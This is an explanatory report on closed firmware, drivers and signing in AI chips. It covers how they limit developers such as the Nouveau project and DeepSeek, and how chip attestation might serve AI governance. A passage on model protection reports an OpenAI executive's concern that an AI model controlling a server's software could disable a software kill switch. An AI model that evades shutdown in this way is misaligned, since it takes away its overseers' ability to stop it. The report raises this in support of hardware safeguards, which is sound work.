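# Closed firmware and low-level software in AI chips: limits on developers and possible uses in governance

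## The software inside and around an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies that train large AI models run thousands of these chips in data centres. Each small group of chips plugs into a host, an ordinary computer with its own central processor (CPU).

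An AI chip depends on several layers of software. The top layer is the AI developer's program, usually written in Python. It calls libraries of ready-made mathematical functions, and a compiler translates code into instructions for the chip. A driver on the host computer gives programs access to the chip. Firmware is software that runs on small control processors inside the chip and manages start-up, power, memory and security. Other software runs the interconnect, the links that join many chips into one system.

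Nvidia and a few other suppliers write most of the software that runs beneath an AI developer's program. Some of it is open for anyone to read and change, but other parts reach customers only as machine code, the raw instructions that a processor executes. Many chips also will not run firmware that the manufacturer has not approved. AI developers therefore cannot change some of what their own machines do. People who work on AI governance are interested in this control because firmware that an owner cannot alter might let outsiders check where a chip is, what software it runs and what work it does, or might let someone limit its use. The extent of both the limits on developers and the possible uses in governance depends on what each layer of software does, and a single matrix multiplication involves nearly every layer.

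### From a line of Python to machine code

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product of matrices A and B, a computer multiplies each entry in row i of A by the matching entry in column j of B and adds up the results. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each this way takes about 69 billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. Neural networks consist largely of such matrix products. Because no entry of the product depends on any other, a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute many entries at once.

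In PyTorch, an open-source framework that many AI developers use, the whole operation is one line, `torch.matmul(A, B)`. Course notes by Mochi Lab describe what happens next. PyTorch checks which device holds the numbers and their format and layout, then passes the job to a library suited to that device. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default on an Nvidia GPU is cuBLAS, which Nvidia describes as a library of highly optimised kernels for basic linear algebra. A kernel here is a small program that runs on the chip in many copies at once. (The kernel of an operating system, discussed below, is instead the core of that system, with full control of the hardware.) cuBLAS picks a kernel that suits the size of the matrices.

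Anyone can read and alter PyTorch's source code, but Nvidia distributes cuBLAS only in compiled form. Developers who are willing to do the tuning themselves can write their own kernels instead of using cuBLAS.

Kernels that developers write themselves must be compiled. Nvidia's tools first translate them into PTX, an intermediate language that is not tied to one chip model. A program called ptxas then turns the PTX into machine code for a particular generation of GPU. Nvidia documents PTX publicly, so other groups have written open-source compilers that generate it. The last step normally still goes through ptxas, whose source code Nvidia does not publish.

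### The driver

Programs use Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, the company's platform for general computing on its chips. The driver beneath CUDA has one part that runs in user space, where ordinary programs run, and another that runs inside the operating system's kernel. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes the route work takes between these two parts and the chip.

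The user-space driver translates the CUDA call into hardware commands and writes them into a block of memory, the pushbuffer. It then adds a 64-bit entry with the block's address and length to a queue, and writes to a "doorbell", a location on the chip, to signal new work. The GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and distributes them to its engines, some of which calculate while others copy data. The Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices in one go, do most of a matrix multiplication. When the engines have finished, a last command writes an agreed value to an agreed place in memory, so the program on the host can tell that the result is ready.

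The user-space driver writes to the doorbell directly, without going through the operating system, which saves the time of switching in and out of the kernel. It uses the kernel part of the driver only for tasks that need special privileges, such as setting up access to memory. Most of the logic that turns a developer's request into commands for the chip is therefore in the user-space part.

In May 2022 Nvidia released the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the pieces of the driver that load into the operating system, under the open-source MIT and GPL licences. Nvidia announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) that the open modules would become the default with driver release 560, and that Grace Hopper and Blackwell, its newest platforms at the time, would work only with them. Nvidia's current driver guide also requires the open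 modules for every generation after Blackwell. Confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from whoever operates the machine, also works only with the open modules.

According to the same guide, the user-space components are identical whichever kernel modules a customer installs. Those components stayed closed. In the Nvidia forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a user asked whether the company would publish other parts of the driver stack. The person who replied said they knew of no plans to do so, and attributed the change of default largely to the expense of testing several versions of the modules side by side.

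Anyone may build and load modified kernel modules, but all the components, including the user-space software, must come from the same release. A company that keeps its own version must reapply its changes each time it updates. It can also offer the changes to Nvidia, which reviews outside contributions and decides what goes into a later release.

Volunteers wrote another Linux driver, Nouveau, but Nvidia's closed CUDA components do not run on it. A newer driver, Nova, is under development in the main Linux kernel, with code from Nvidia. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in November that part of Nova's support for sharing a GPU between virtual machines would arrive in Linux 7.5, and the rest no earlier than 7.6. *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (Linuxiac, 2026) describes an experimental third-party replacement for Nvidia's core kernel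 module, but the replacement still needs Nvidia's closed user-space software.

### Firmware on the GPU System Processor

The published modules are only one half of Nvidia's low-level driver, and the other half runs on the chip. Since the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia GPUs have carried a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor that takes over initialisation and management work from the host's CPU. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's description of a driver split between a host portion and a GSP portion. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* explains that the two sides communicate through a pair of message queues, one for commands and one for status. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* lists speed as an advantage, since the GSP can reach the chip's internals with less delay than the CPU can.

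GSP firmware prepares the chip before a matrix multiplication and manages it while the multiplication runs, including its clock speeds and temperature. The firmware does none of the arithmetic, but it affects how fast the multiplication runs and whether it runs at all.

The GSP also helps to explain what Nvidia published and when. In 2022 Nvidia said that the gradual rollout of the GSP had made the open modules ready for data centres, and the modules do not support GPUs older than Turing, the first generation with a GSP. By the time Nvidia opened the host-side code, much of the management work had moved into closed firmware. A programmer who reads the modules can see which requests go to the GSP and what comes back, but not how the firmware carries out those requests.

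Replacing the driver does not remove the firmware either. Nouveau has been able to load Nvidia's GSP firmware files since Linux 6.7, and it cannot work without them on graphics cards from the RTX 40 series onwards. The files for three series of cards came to 62 MB. Nvidia does not keep the interface between driver and firmware stable, so new versions of its driver bring revised firmware, and Nouveau's programmers have to adapt their code to support newer hardware.

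### Digital signatures and the root of trust

A skilled engineer could in principle write different firmware for the GSP, but the chip would not run it without Nvidia's digital signature.

A digital signature is a number that accompanies a file and shows that the holder of a particular private key approved exactly that file. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. A hash function condenses the file into a short fingerprint, h, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The signer then combines h with the private key. In the RSA scheme, the signature is s = h^d mod N, where d is the private key and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Real systems add some padding to h first. Anyone who has the public numbers e and N can compute s^e mod N and check whether the result matches the file's fingerprint. A forger would need d, and the known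 ways of finding it from the public numbers amount to factoring N, which ordinary computers can't do in practice when N is large enough.

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the code does or whether the code is sound.

The public key must also be protected from replacement. If it were stored in ordinary memory, an intruder could swap it for their own key and sign whatever they liked. Manufacturers therefore fix the key, or its fingerprint, in read-only memory or in fuses that can be burned only once. Together with the chip's secret keys, this forms the root of trust, on which all the chip's other security checks depend. No deeper check verifies the root of trust itself, so customers have to trust the manufacturer.

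How this works on the H100, a data-centre GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, is known mainly from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who pieced it together at IBM Research and Ohio State University:

1. A Foundation Security Processor (FSP) on the GPU starts first. Code in read-only memory checks the FSP's own firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too.
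2. The driver on the host places two firmware files in memory, both with Nvidia's signature, and sends the FSP the location of the first, a small loader.
3. The FSP copies the loader and verifies its signature. Only then can the loader run.
4. The loader reserves memory on the GPU, copies in the main GSP firmware, verifies that as well, and starts it.

Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. The driver on the host only delivers the firmware files, so rewriting it does not let anyone approve firmware. Nvidia could therefore publish its kernel modules without giving up control over which firmware runs inside the chip.

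Nvidia also burns a unique identity key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture and signs a certificate for that key. Using keys that trace back to it, the chip can sign a report, called an attestation, that lets someone elsewhere check the chip's identity and firmware.

Much of this remains undocumented. Nvidia shows the FSP, the GSP and another security processor, SEC2, in public diagrams but explains little about what each one does. Gu and colleagues inferred their roles by watching the traffic between driver and chip and comparing it with patents and talks, which do not always agree. For example, Nvidia said in one talk that the FSP handles attestation, but its patents assign that job to SEC2. The roles also change between chip generations. On Hopper the FSP starts the GSP, but the driver code suggests that SEC2 can do so from Blackwell onwards.

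### Across the interconnect to a second chip

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers split the matrices across several. To compute the product AB, for example, two chips can each hold half the columns of B, multiply A by that half, and exchange results so that both have the full product. On Nvidia's larger systems, the exchange runs over NVLink, a high-speed link between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches.

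Nvidia also writes the software that manages the links. For systems with older switches, it supplies a kernel driver and a privileged program, Fabric Manager, that directs the driver. On racks of its GB200 systems, a program called NMX-Controller runs the corresponding services, according to Nvidia's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, and operators can configure them from the command line or from their own software.

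The operator mostly configures which GPUs can communicate with each other. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* defines an NVLink domain as a set of machines that can communicate over NVLink. By default, all the GPUs in a domain can reach one another, but an administrator can divide them into partitions isolated in hardware. The rack's owner chooses the partitions, and Nvidia's software applies them.

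### AMD, Google and Amazon

Modular's *blas* lists rocBLAS and hipBLASLt as the counterparts to cuBLAS from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. AMD publishes the source code of both libraries and of most of ROCm, its equivalent of CUDA. Its kernel driver is part of the main Linux kernel. A developer can therefore follow a matrix multiplication much further down in readable code than on an Nvidia chip, but can't read the source of the firmware, which AMD distributes as binary files. When Nvidia's GSP files were added to the Linux firmware collection, Phoronix put AMD's share of the collection at 80 MB, covering a decade of its GPUs as well as its data-centre accelerators.

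Most outside users rent Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips through the two companies' own clouds. Google has open-sourced XLA, the compiler framework it uses with TPUs, and Amazon provides a software kit called Neuron. But the company that designed the chips also keeps them in data centres it runs and controls their firmware, so customers could not install different firmware even if all of its code were public. Customers who rent Nvidia chips are in a similar position, except that a cloud company stands between them and Nvidia.

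### Three kinds of restriction

People call all of this "closed", but the word covers restrictions that work in different ways and do not always come together.

One way software can be closed is through secrecy. Outsiders cannot read the source of cuBLAS, the user-space CUDA driver or the GSP firmware, so they have to judge what the code does largely from how it behaves. Secrecy alone does not stop anyone from running other code instead, and some developers do write their own kernels.

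A signature check prevents the GSP from starting with firmware that Nvidia has not signed, however well an outsider understands the chip.

Licences add a legal restriction. Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the end-user licence agreement for CUDA and the driver, bars users from reverse engineering the software, which means working out from the machine code how it functions. Users also may not modify the software beyond what the agreement allows, or bypass its security and authentication mechanisms. They may use the toolkit to develop applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs, and may not disassemble the code it generates to translate it for another maker's chips. Nvidia can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within thirty days. The licence binds only people who accepted it and whom Nvidia can reach through a court, whereas a signature check works equally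 well against smugglers who never accepted it.

Sound Open Firmware, a project for the small audio processors in Intel-based computers, is unrelated to AI but shows that a signature check can restrict developers without the other two restrictions. Its source code is public and openly licensed, so anyone may read it, change it and compile the result. But Intel's audio processors have run only signed firmware since the Skylake generation of 2015. Most computer makers keep Intel's default key, according to the project's *Code Signing and Intel SOF Binaries*, and on those machines only Intel can sign firmware, so users cannot run a version they have changed.

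Chromebooks are an exception. According to Sound Open Firmware's *Overview of Intel hardware platforms*, Intel models since 2019 or 2020 accept a community key, and the project has published the private half, so anyone can sign audio firmware that these laptops will run. The source and licence are the same as on other computers, and the difference comes from the computer maker's choice of key.

| Software | Can outsiders read the source? | Does the chip require the maker's signature? | Does the licence forbid changes? |
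|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Yes | No | No |
| cuBLAS and the user-space CUDA driver | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia's open kernel modules | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia's GSP firmware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sound Open Firmware, most Intel computers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sound Open Firmware, recent Intel Chromebooks | Yes | No, anyone can sign | No |

Nvidia could in principle publish the source code of its GSP firmware and keep the signing key, the same arrangement that Sound Open Firmware has on most Intel computers. Outsiders could then examine the code without being able to change what the chips run. They would still need to confirm that the signed file on a chip came from the published source, for instance by compiling the source themselves and comparing the result with that file.

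## What AI developers cannot change, and what it costs them

An AI developer who cannot change a chip's firmware may lose speed, struggle to find out why the chip malfunctions, and be unable to protect a model that runs on it. The published evidence is strongest on speed, and the clearest example is Nouveau, the independent Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs.

### Nouveau and the clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Nvidia GPUs start at a low clock speed and the driver has to raise it, which programmers call reclocking. A chip that stays at a third of its intended clock speed does roughly a third of the arithmetic, however well the rest of the driver works. Nvidia published little about its GPUs, so Nouveau's programmers learned how the chips worked largely by observing Nvidia's own driver. They added the first support for reclocking in 2014, eight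 years after the project's announcement.

From the second generation of Nvidia's Maxwell chips onwards, more observation could not solve the problem, because only firmware signed by Nvidia could change the clock speed. Hackaday, a technology site, complained in 2022 that this firmware had a closed interface and that Nvidia had been uncooperative since introducing the restriction. According to Nouveau's status page, there is still "little hope" of reclocking for second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chips. Volta includes the V100, which Nvidia sold to data centres for AI. Owners of some older cards can choose a performance level by hand, so in this respect Nouveau supports those cards better than the later ones.

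On Turing and later chips, the GSP firmware solved the problem by adjusting the clock speed automatically once Nouveau has loaded it. Nouveau's programmers regained the speed by relying on more of Nvidia's closed code than before, and they still cannot change how that code manages the clock.

The remaining speed gap has other causes. NVK is Nouveau's driver for Vulkan, an open standard for graphics and computing. Its lead developer, Ekstrand (2025), reported in *Nouveau/NVK Update* that NVK multiplies matrices at about 90% of the speed of Nvidia's driver. Correcting the settings of a small, fast memory near the arithmetic units had doubled NVK's speed at this task. Nvidia also supplied the real latencies of its instructions (the time each takes to deliver a result), which replaced worst-case values that the programmers had found by reverse engineering. A new scheduler, which reorders instructions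 so that the chip waits less, cut the estimated number of cycles by 14%.

The project is also short of documentation, hardware and people. Nvidia released the technical definitions for its Blackwell chips after a delay, and one programmer never got a Blackwell card. Three people, none of them full-time, did most of the work on the kernel driver, and Ekstrand said they were "barely keeping the lights on".

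The 90% figure suggests that once the firmware has set the clock, outsiders can write most of the code that makes matrix multiplication fast. However, the figure does not apply directly to an AI data centre. Nouveau doesn't run CUDA, and Ekstrand (2025) wrote in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* that the team had not tested Hopper, the H100's generation, because most members had no access to a Hopper GPU.

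### What DeepSeek changed without touching the firmware

A well-staffed AI lab can go much further. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the US export rules of the time. The main difference for AI is in the interconnect. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink carries 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) instead of the H100's 900.

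The slower link mattered because V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. During training, though, each layer's experts are spread across 64 GPUs in eight machines, so the GPUs constantly have to send tokens to one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the resulting ratio of computation to communication at about one to one.

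DeepSeek's engineers changed the model to suit the network. GPUs in the same machine exchange data over NVLink, at about 160 GB/s in practice. Between machines they use InfiniBand, a data-centre network, at about 40 GB/s per GPU. If a token's eight experts sit in eight different machines, the sender must send eight copies over InfiniBand. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four machines. The sender transmits one copy to each machine, and NVLink carries it to the right GPUs inside, so the InfiniBand transfer takes at most half as long as it would with eight machines. The engineers also wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, in which each GPU calculates on one batch of data while it exchanges another.

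DeepSeek wrote its own kernels to exchange data between GPUs. An Nvidia GPU consists largely of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of arithmetic units that run kernels. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 SMs for moving data. It wrote custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's intermediate language, and used an automated search to find the best size for the data chunks. As a result, the transfers used less of the chip's cache and interfered less with the other SMs.

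PTX is part of Nvidia's CUDA platform, so DeepSeek's use of it did not bypass Nvidia's driver or firmware. However, the installation notes for *DeepEP*, the communication library that DeepSeek later published, refer to PTX usage with undefined behaviour, meaning that Nvidia does not guarantee what the instructions will do. Such code may work on one generation of chips and fail on the next, and the library has a setting that turns those instructions off.

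The engineers also had to deal with the limited precision of the H800's arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16-bit format. But the H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up FP8 products, and long sums lose information at low precision. With four significant digits, for example, 5,000 + 0.4 rounds to 5,000, no matter how many times you add the 0.4. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, summing 4,096 products for each entry of the result, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

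DeepSeek addressed this by splitting long sums into short ones. A sum of 4,096 products becomes 32 sums of 128, each too short to lose much precision. After each short sum, a kernel moves the result from the Tensor Cores to the GPU's general arithmetic units, which add it to a running total with 32-bit precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of its value in training with 16-bit numbers.

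### What DeepSeek asked chip makers to change

These workarounds used 20 SMs, 15% of the chip's SMs, to move data, which left their Tensor Cores idle. If separate hardware moved the data, the GPU would have 132 SMs for calculation instead of 112, or 18% more. The real gain in speed would be smaller, because memory speed and other limits would remain.

Zhao and colleagues designed a number format, LogFMT, that stores the logarithms of numbers. In tests on models with about seven billion parameters, the 8-bit version preserved accuracy better than FP8. But when the engineers built the conversion into the exchange of data between GPUs, it added 50 to 100% overhead, so DeepSeek dropped the format.

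Both of DeepSeek's papers include requests to hardware makers. The table lists the main requests and what a supplier would have to change to meet them.

| Request | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| A co-processor that handles communication, so that SMs don't have to | Circuits |
| More precision when Tensor Cores add up FP8 products | Circuits |
| Tensor Cores that apply a separate scaling factor to each small group of numbers | Circuits (Nvidia added a version of this in Blackwell) |
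| Units that compress and decompress data for the network | Circuits |
| Priorities for different kinds of traffic on the links | For the link between CPU and GPU, access for ordinary programs to a traffic label |
| Detection of errors that current memory checks miss | Mostly circuits |
| Diagnostic tools for customers | Software and documentation |

Most items on the list would require changes to the chip's circuits. Even if DeepSeek had been able to read and rewrite all of the H800's firmware, it could not have added a communication co-processor or widened the registers in the Tensor Cores.

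Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the speed of the links between GPUs limits a trained model's speed in answering users. The calculation assumes that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, including one that receives every token, as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. One layer must therefore move 3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes, or about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds at InfiniBand's nominal 50 GB/s. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, so each of the model's 61 layers needs twice that time. This adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's GB200 racks, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical limits, but the 18-fold difference between them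 comes entirely from the speed of the links.

For a few items on the list, DeepSeek lacked access to something that already existed. The traffic label is one example, and Zhao and colleagues write that letting ordinary programs set it would be enough. In an earlier case, such access removed a delay from every message. Normally a GPU with data to send has to go through a program on the CPU to alert the network card, but a feature called InfiniBand GPUDirect Async lets the GPU alert the card itself. DeepSeek uses this feature when it serves its models, and wants all accelerator makers to support something similar.

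### AI systems that write chip code

Work like DeepSeek's used to require rare specialists, but AI systems now do some of it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide up the matrix multiplications in a kernel used for training Gemini. The kernel ran 23% faster on average and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The work took days, while engineers had previously needed months.

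AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, by about 32% on GPUs. It did this by editing intermediate code from Google's XLA compiler, code that human engineers rarely modify.

Developers have since used AI to help design the chips themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models that it designed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI said its own models sped up parts of the design and optimisation.

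The two AlphaEvolve speed-ups came from changes to kernels and compiler output, which developers could already modify. As AI makes that work easier, a larger share of the remaining limits on developers will come from parts they can't change, such as circuits and signed firmware. Even if an AI system wrote perfect firmware for an H100, developers couldn't run it without Nvidia's signature.

### CUDA programs on other chips

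A lab unhappy with Nvidia's restrictions could move its programs to another maker's chips, but Nvidia's licence limits how it can do so. Under the current terms, last updated in January 2026, developers may use the CUDA toolkit only for applications for Nvidia GPUs. They also may not take apart the toolkit's output, which includes compiled programs, "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform".

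This clause is aimed at translation layers, programs that let software compiled for Nvidia GPUs run on other chips. It appeared in Nvidia's online terms in 2021. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, the licence text installed with CUDA 11.4 and 11.5 did not contain the clause, but the text installed with version 11.6 and later did. The article names Chinese GPU makers and ZLUDA, an open-source translation layer for AMD's GPUs, among the likely targets.

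AMD had funded work on ZLUDA, then quietly stopped. In 2024 it asked the developer, Andrzej Janik, to take the code down, although he said AMD had approved its release by email. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* links the request to the legal trouble that Nvidia's terms could have caused AMD, but this is the outlet's interpretation. Janik vowed to rebuild the project.

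The clause is probably a small obstacle for a large AI lab. It restricts what people do with compiled programs and doesn't mention source code. A lab has the source code of its own programs, so it can adapt them and compile them with another chipmaker's tools. The clause is a bigger obstacle for users who have only the compiled version of someone else's software.

Tuning code for Nvidia chips ties a lab to the company more firmly than the licence does. The PTX instructions that DeepSeek tuned for the H800 have no direct equivalent on AMD or Google chips, so its engineers would have to rewrite the kernels that use them. Labs that have done more to get around one chip's limits therefore lose more work if they switch to another.

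### Labs with chips of their own

If closed firmware seriously slowed AI development, labs that control their own chips should have a clear advantage. Google is the best test because it designs its TPUs, controls their firmware and trains its Gemini models on them. OpenAI grew using other companies' hardware. Its *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* calls Microsoft's computing capacity and Nvidia's chips "foundational" to that growth. Google and OpenAI have both built leading models, and DeepSeek built a strong one with fewer chips and slower links between them.

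This comparison can rule out a severe handicap but not a small one. Google and OpenAI differ in data, staff, money and much else, and a loss of a few per cent would be undetectable among those differences. Avoiding that loss would still be worth a great deal to a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

OpenAI also says little about firmware when explaining why it wanted its own chip. The company writes that it looks for the best mix of capability, speed, reliability, efficiency and cost for each kind of work. Different chips lead on different measures, so it also buys from AMD and Cerebras, among others. Its own chip, Jalapeño, gives it a say in the circuits, which were the subject of most of DeepSeek's requests. OpenAI still relies on Broadcom for the silicon implementation and networking. It planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, so there is little experience to judge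 the chip by.

Some labs gain partial control over the low-level software without owning the chips. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for them. A customer of that size can also influence a supplier's next design. A university group or start-up that rents the same chips by the hour has to use them as they are.

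The evidence on speed suggests that large labs lose only a modest amount of performance to closed firmware and low-level software. Signed firmware severely limited Nouveau because Nvidia's firmware had a function that Nouveau needed and could not use. Nvidia's paying customers get that function with the official driver, and their complaints are mostly about the hardware.

### Finding and repairing faults

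Closed firmware is a bigger problem for labs when something goes wrong. A lab that finds a bug in its own kernel can fix it the same day. If the bug is in the GSP firmware, the lab can report it, avoid whatever triggers it, and wait for Nvidia to write and sign a new version. Under its standard licence, Nvidia may provide patches and updates "at its option", supplies the software with all its faults, and limits its total liability to ten US dollars. Large customers may well have support contracts with better terms, but they still depend on Nvidia for the repair.

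Links between chips often cause problems. Zhao and colleagues report that both NVLink and InfiniBand tend to disconnect intermittently, and that even a short interruption can severely slow a large job or make it fail. An operator can replace a cable or restart the job from a saved copy, but only the supplier can fix a fault in the closed software that manages the link.

Sometimes a function that a lab wants is not yet available. DeepSeek wanted each network card to spread its traffic over several separate networks, so that one failed port would not cut off a GPU. Its Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards did not fully support this, so DeepSeek built a simpler version of the design. The next model, ConnectX-8, supports four such networks.

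Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because the chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The wrong result then spreads through later calculations and can damage the model. Error-correcting codes in memory chips miss some errors that affect several bits at once, and they do not catch arithmetic mistakes.

Developers can catch some of these errors with checksums. To check a product C = AB, a program adds up each column of A, which gives a single row of numbers, and multiplies that row by B. The result should equal the column sums of C, apart from rounding. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the check adds roughly one row of work to every 4,096. A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but a developer needs access to the chip's internals to find out whether the cause was a worn circuit, a badly chosen voltage or a mistake in firmware.

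Zhao and colleagues therefore ask suppliers to include full diagnostic tools with their hardware as standard, so that customers can check their own systems for hidden corruption. They write that developers now depend on improvised checks in their own programs, which are not enough to protect a whole system.

The licence bans reverse engineering, which limits customers' own investigations. A lab with a failing training run also rarely has time for an investigation like the one Gu and colleagues did on the H100. The total harm to developers is hard to estimate because a dropped link or a wrong number looks the same from outside whatever caused it.

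### Protecting models

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Encryption protects the file in storage and on the network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and on an ordinary server, whoever controls the host can then read them from memory.

A lab can close this gap only if the chip receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them internally and keeps the host from reading them. The lab also needs an attestation that the chip is genuine, so that it does not give the decryption key to a program imitating one. Attestation relies on the manufacturer's key inside the chip, so a lab cannot add attestation later in software.

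Suppliers offered confidential computing on CPUs for years before they offered it on GPUs in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1. Until then, labs that trained on GPUs had to rely on locked buildings, trusted staff and secure host software.

AI companies have publicly asked for more. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures, including trusted computing for accelerators. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the aim was to let a lab verify each GPU cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they were loaded. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to bring partners' hardware into line with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements".

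In a keynote in September 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, proposed measures including real-time kill switches in AI clusters, telemetry that could reveal abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* also covered the keynote. Ho was concerned about the AI models themselves. A model that gained control of a server's software might be able to disable a software kill switch, but a hardware switch would be harder for it to reach.

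Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes two designs. In the first, the accelerator itself supports confidential computing. The second is for accelerators that lack this support, and it extends the protection of an enclave, an isolated area on the host's CPU, to the accelerator. A lab can start with the second design without waiting for a new generation of chips, but more of the protection then depends on software outside the accelerator.

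Using several suppliers makes protecting model weights harder because, as elsiejang1 points out, a model is only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that holds a copy. A lab that spreads its work over Nvidia, AMD and its own chips gains bargaining power and more choice of hardware, but needs adequate protection on all of them.

The labs making these requests want chips to enforce more rules, and signed firmware helps with this. The signature check that stops a lab from repairing the firmware also stops an intruder from installing a version that leaks the weights. A company that designs its own chip can in principle keep the signing key, which lets it repair the firmware and still keep intruders out, as long as it guards the key well. Everyone else depends on the manufacturer's key and needs a way to check remotely which firmware a chip is running before trusting it with a model.

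## How a chip can prove what firmware it runs

Nvidia defines attestation as cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software to establish trust between parties. For a GPU, the signed report on its identity and firmware contains those claims. Cryptography is needed because the person who wants the report often has no reason to trust the computer that delivers it.

Telemetry, the measurements of power, temperature and utilisation that a machine reports about itself, has no such protection. Nvidia's *Architecture* page for its monitoring software shows a reading passing from the GPU through the driver and two layers of management software to a program on the host, which sends it on. The machine's operator controls all the software on the host, so anyone who relies on the reading must also trust the operator. An attestation also passes through the host, but the chip first signs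 it with a key that the host never holds. Software on the host can lose or withhold the attestation, but any change to it would invalidate the signature.

Attestation also differs from control, which changes what the chip does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses both as ways to enforce a treaty. Chips could sign certificates confirming how they produced their results, as evidence for inspectors to act on, or they could refuse to run work that breaks the rules, without an inspector having to decide. Nvidia's attestation only supplies evidence, so a chip that fails the check keeps working unless a person or another program acts on the result.

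### What the chip measures and signs

Gu and colleagues also traced how the H100 gets from the identity key in its fuses to a signed report:

1. During start-up, the chip computes a hash, or fingerprint, of its firmware and of other components and settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The chip mixes a secret from its fuses with some of the firmware measurements to produce a second pair of keys, the attestation key. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for this new key.
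3. When a request arrives, the chip puts its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key.

In simplified form, the attestation key is K = f(s, h), where s is the chip's secret, h is the hash of the firmware and f is a function that is impractical to reverse. Different firmware changes h and therefore K, so a certificate issued for a chip with one firmware version does not match the key that the same chip produces with another. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of the attestation check, includes whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

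The H100's report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its store of reference values, the measurements cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up, settings that can change while the chip runs, and small pieces of code that the driver loads onto the chip. The firmware includes the VBIOS, which is stored on the GPU's board and helps start the GPU.

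The signature check at start-up keeps unsigned firmware off the chip, but it accepts any version Nvidia has signed, and nobody outside the machine can see the check happen. The measurements record which firmware version and settings the chip has, in a form the chip can show to others.

Other parts of an AI system can produce attestations too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip and several network cards, including the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8.

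### Why every request contains a new random number

A signature on a report stays mathematically valid for years. Without further protection, an operator could save a good report and present it again after the chip has changed.

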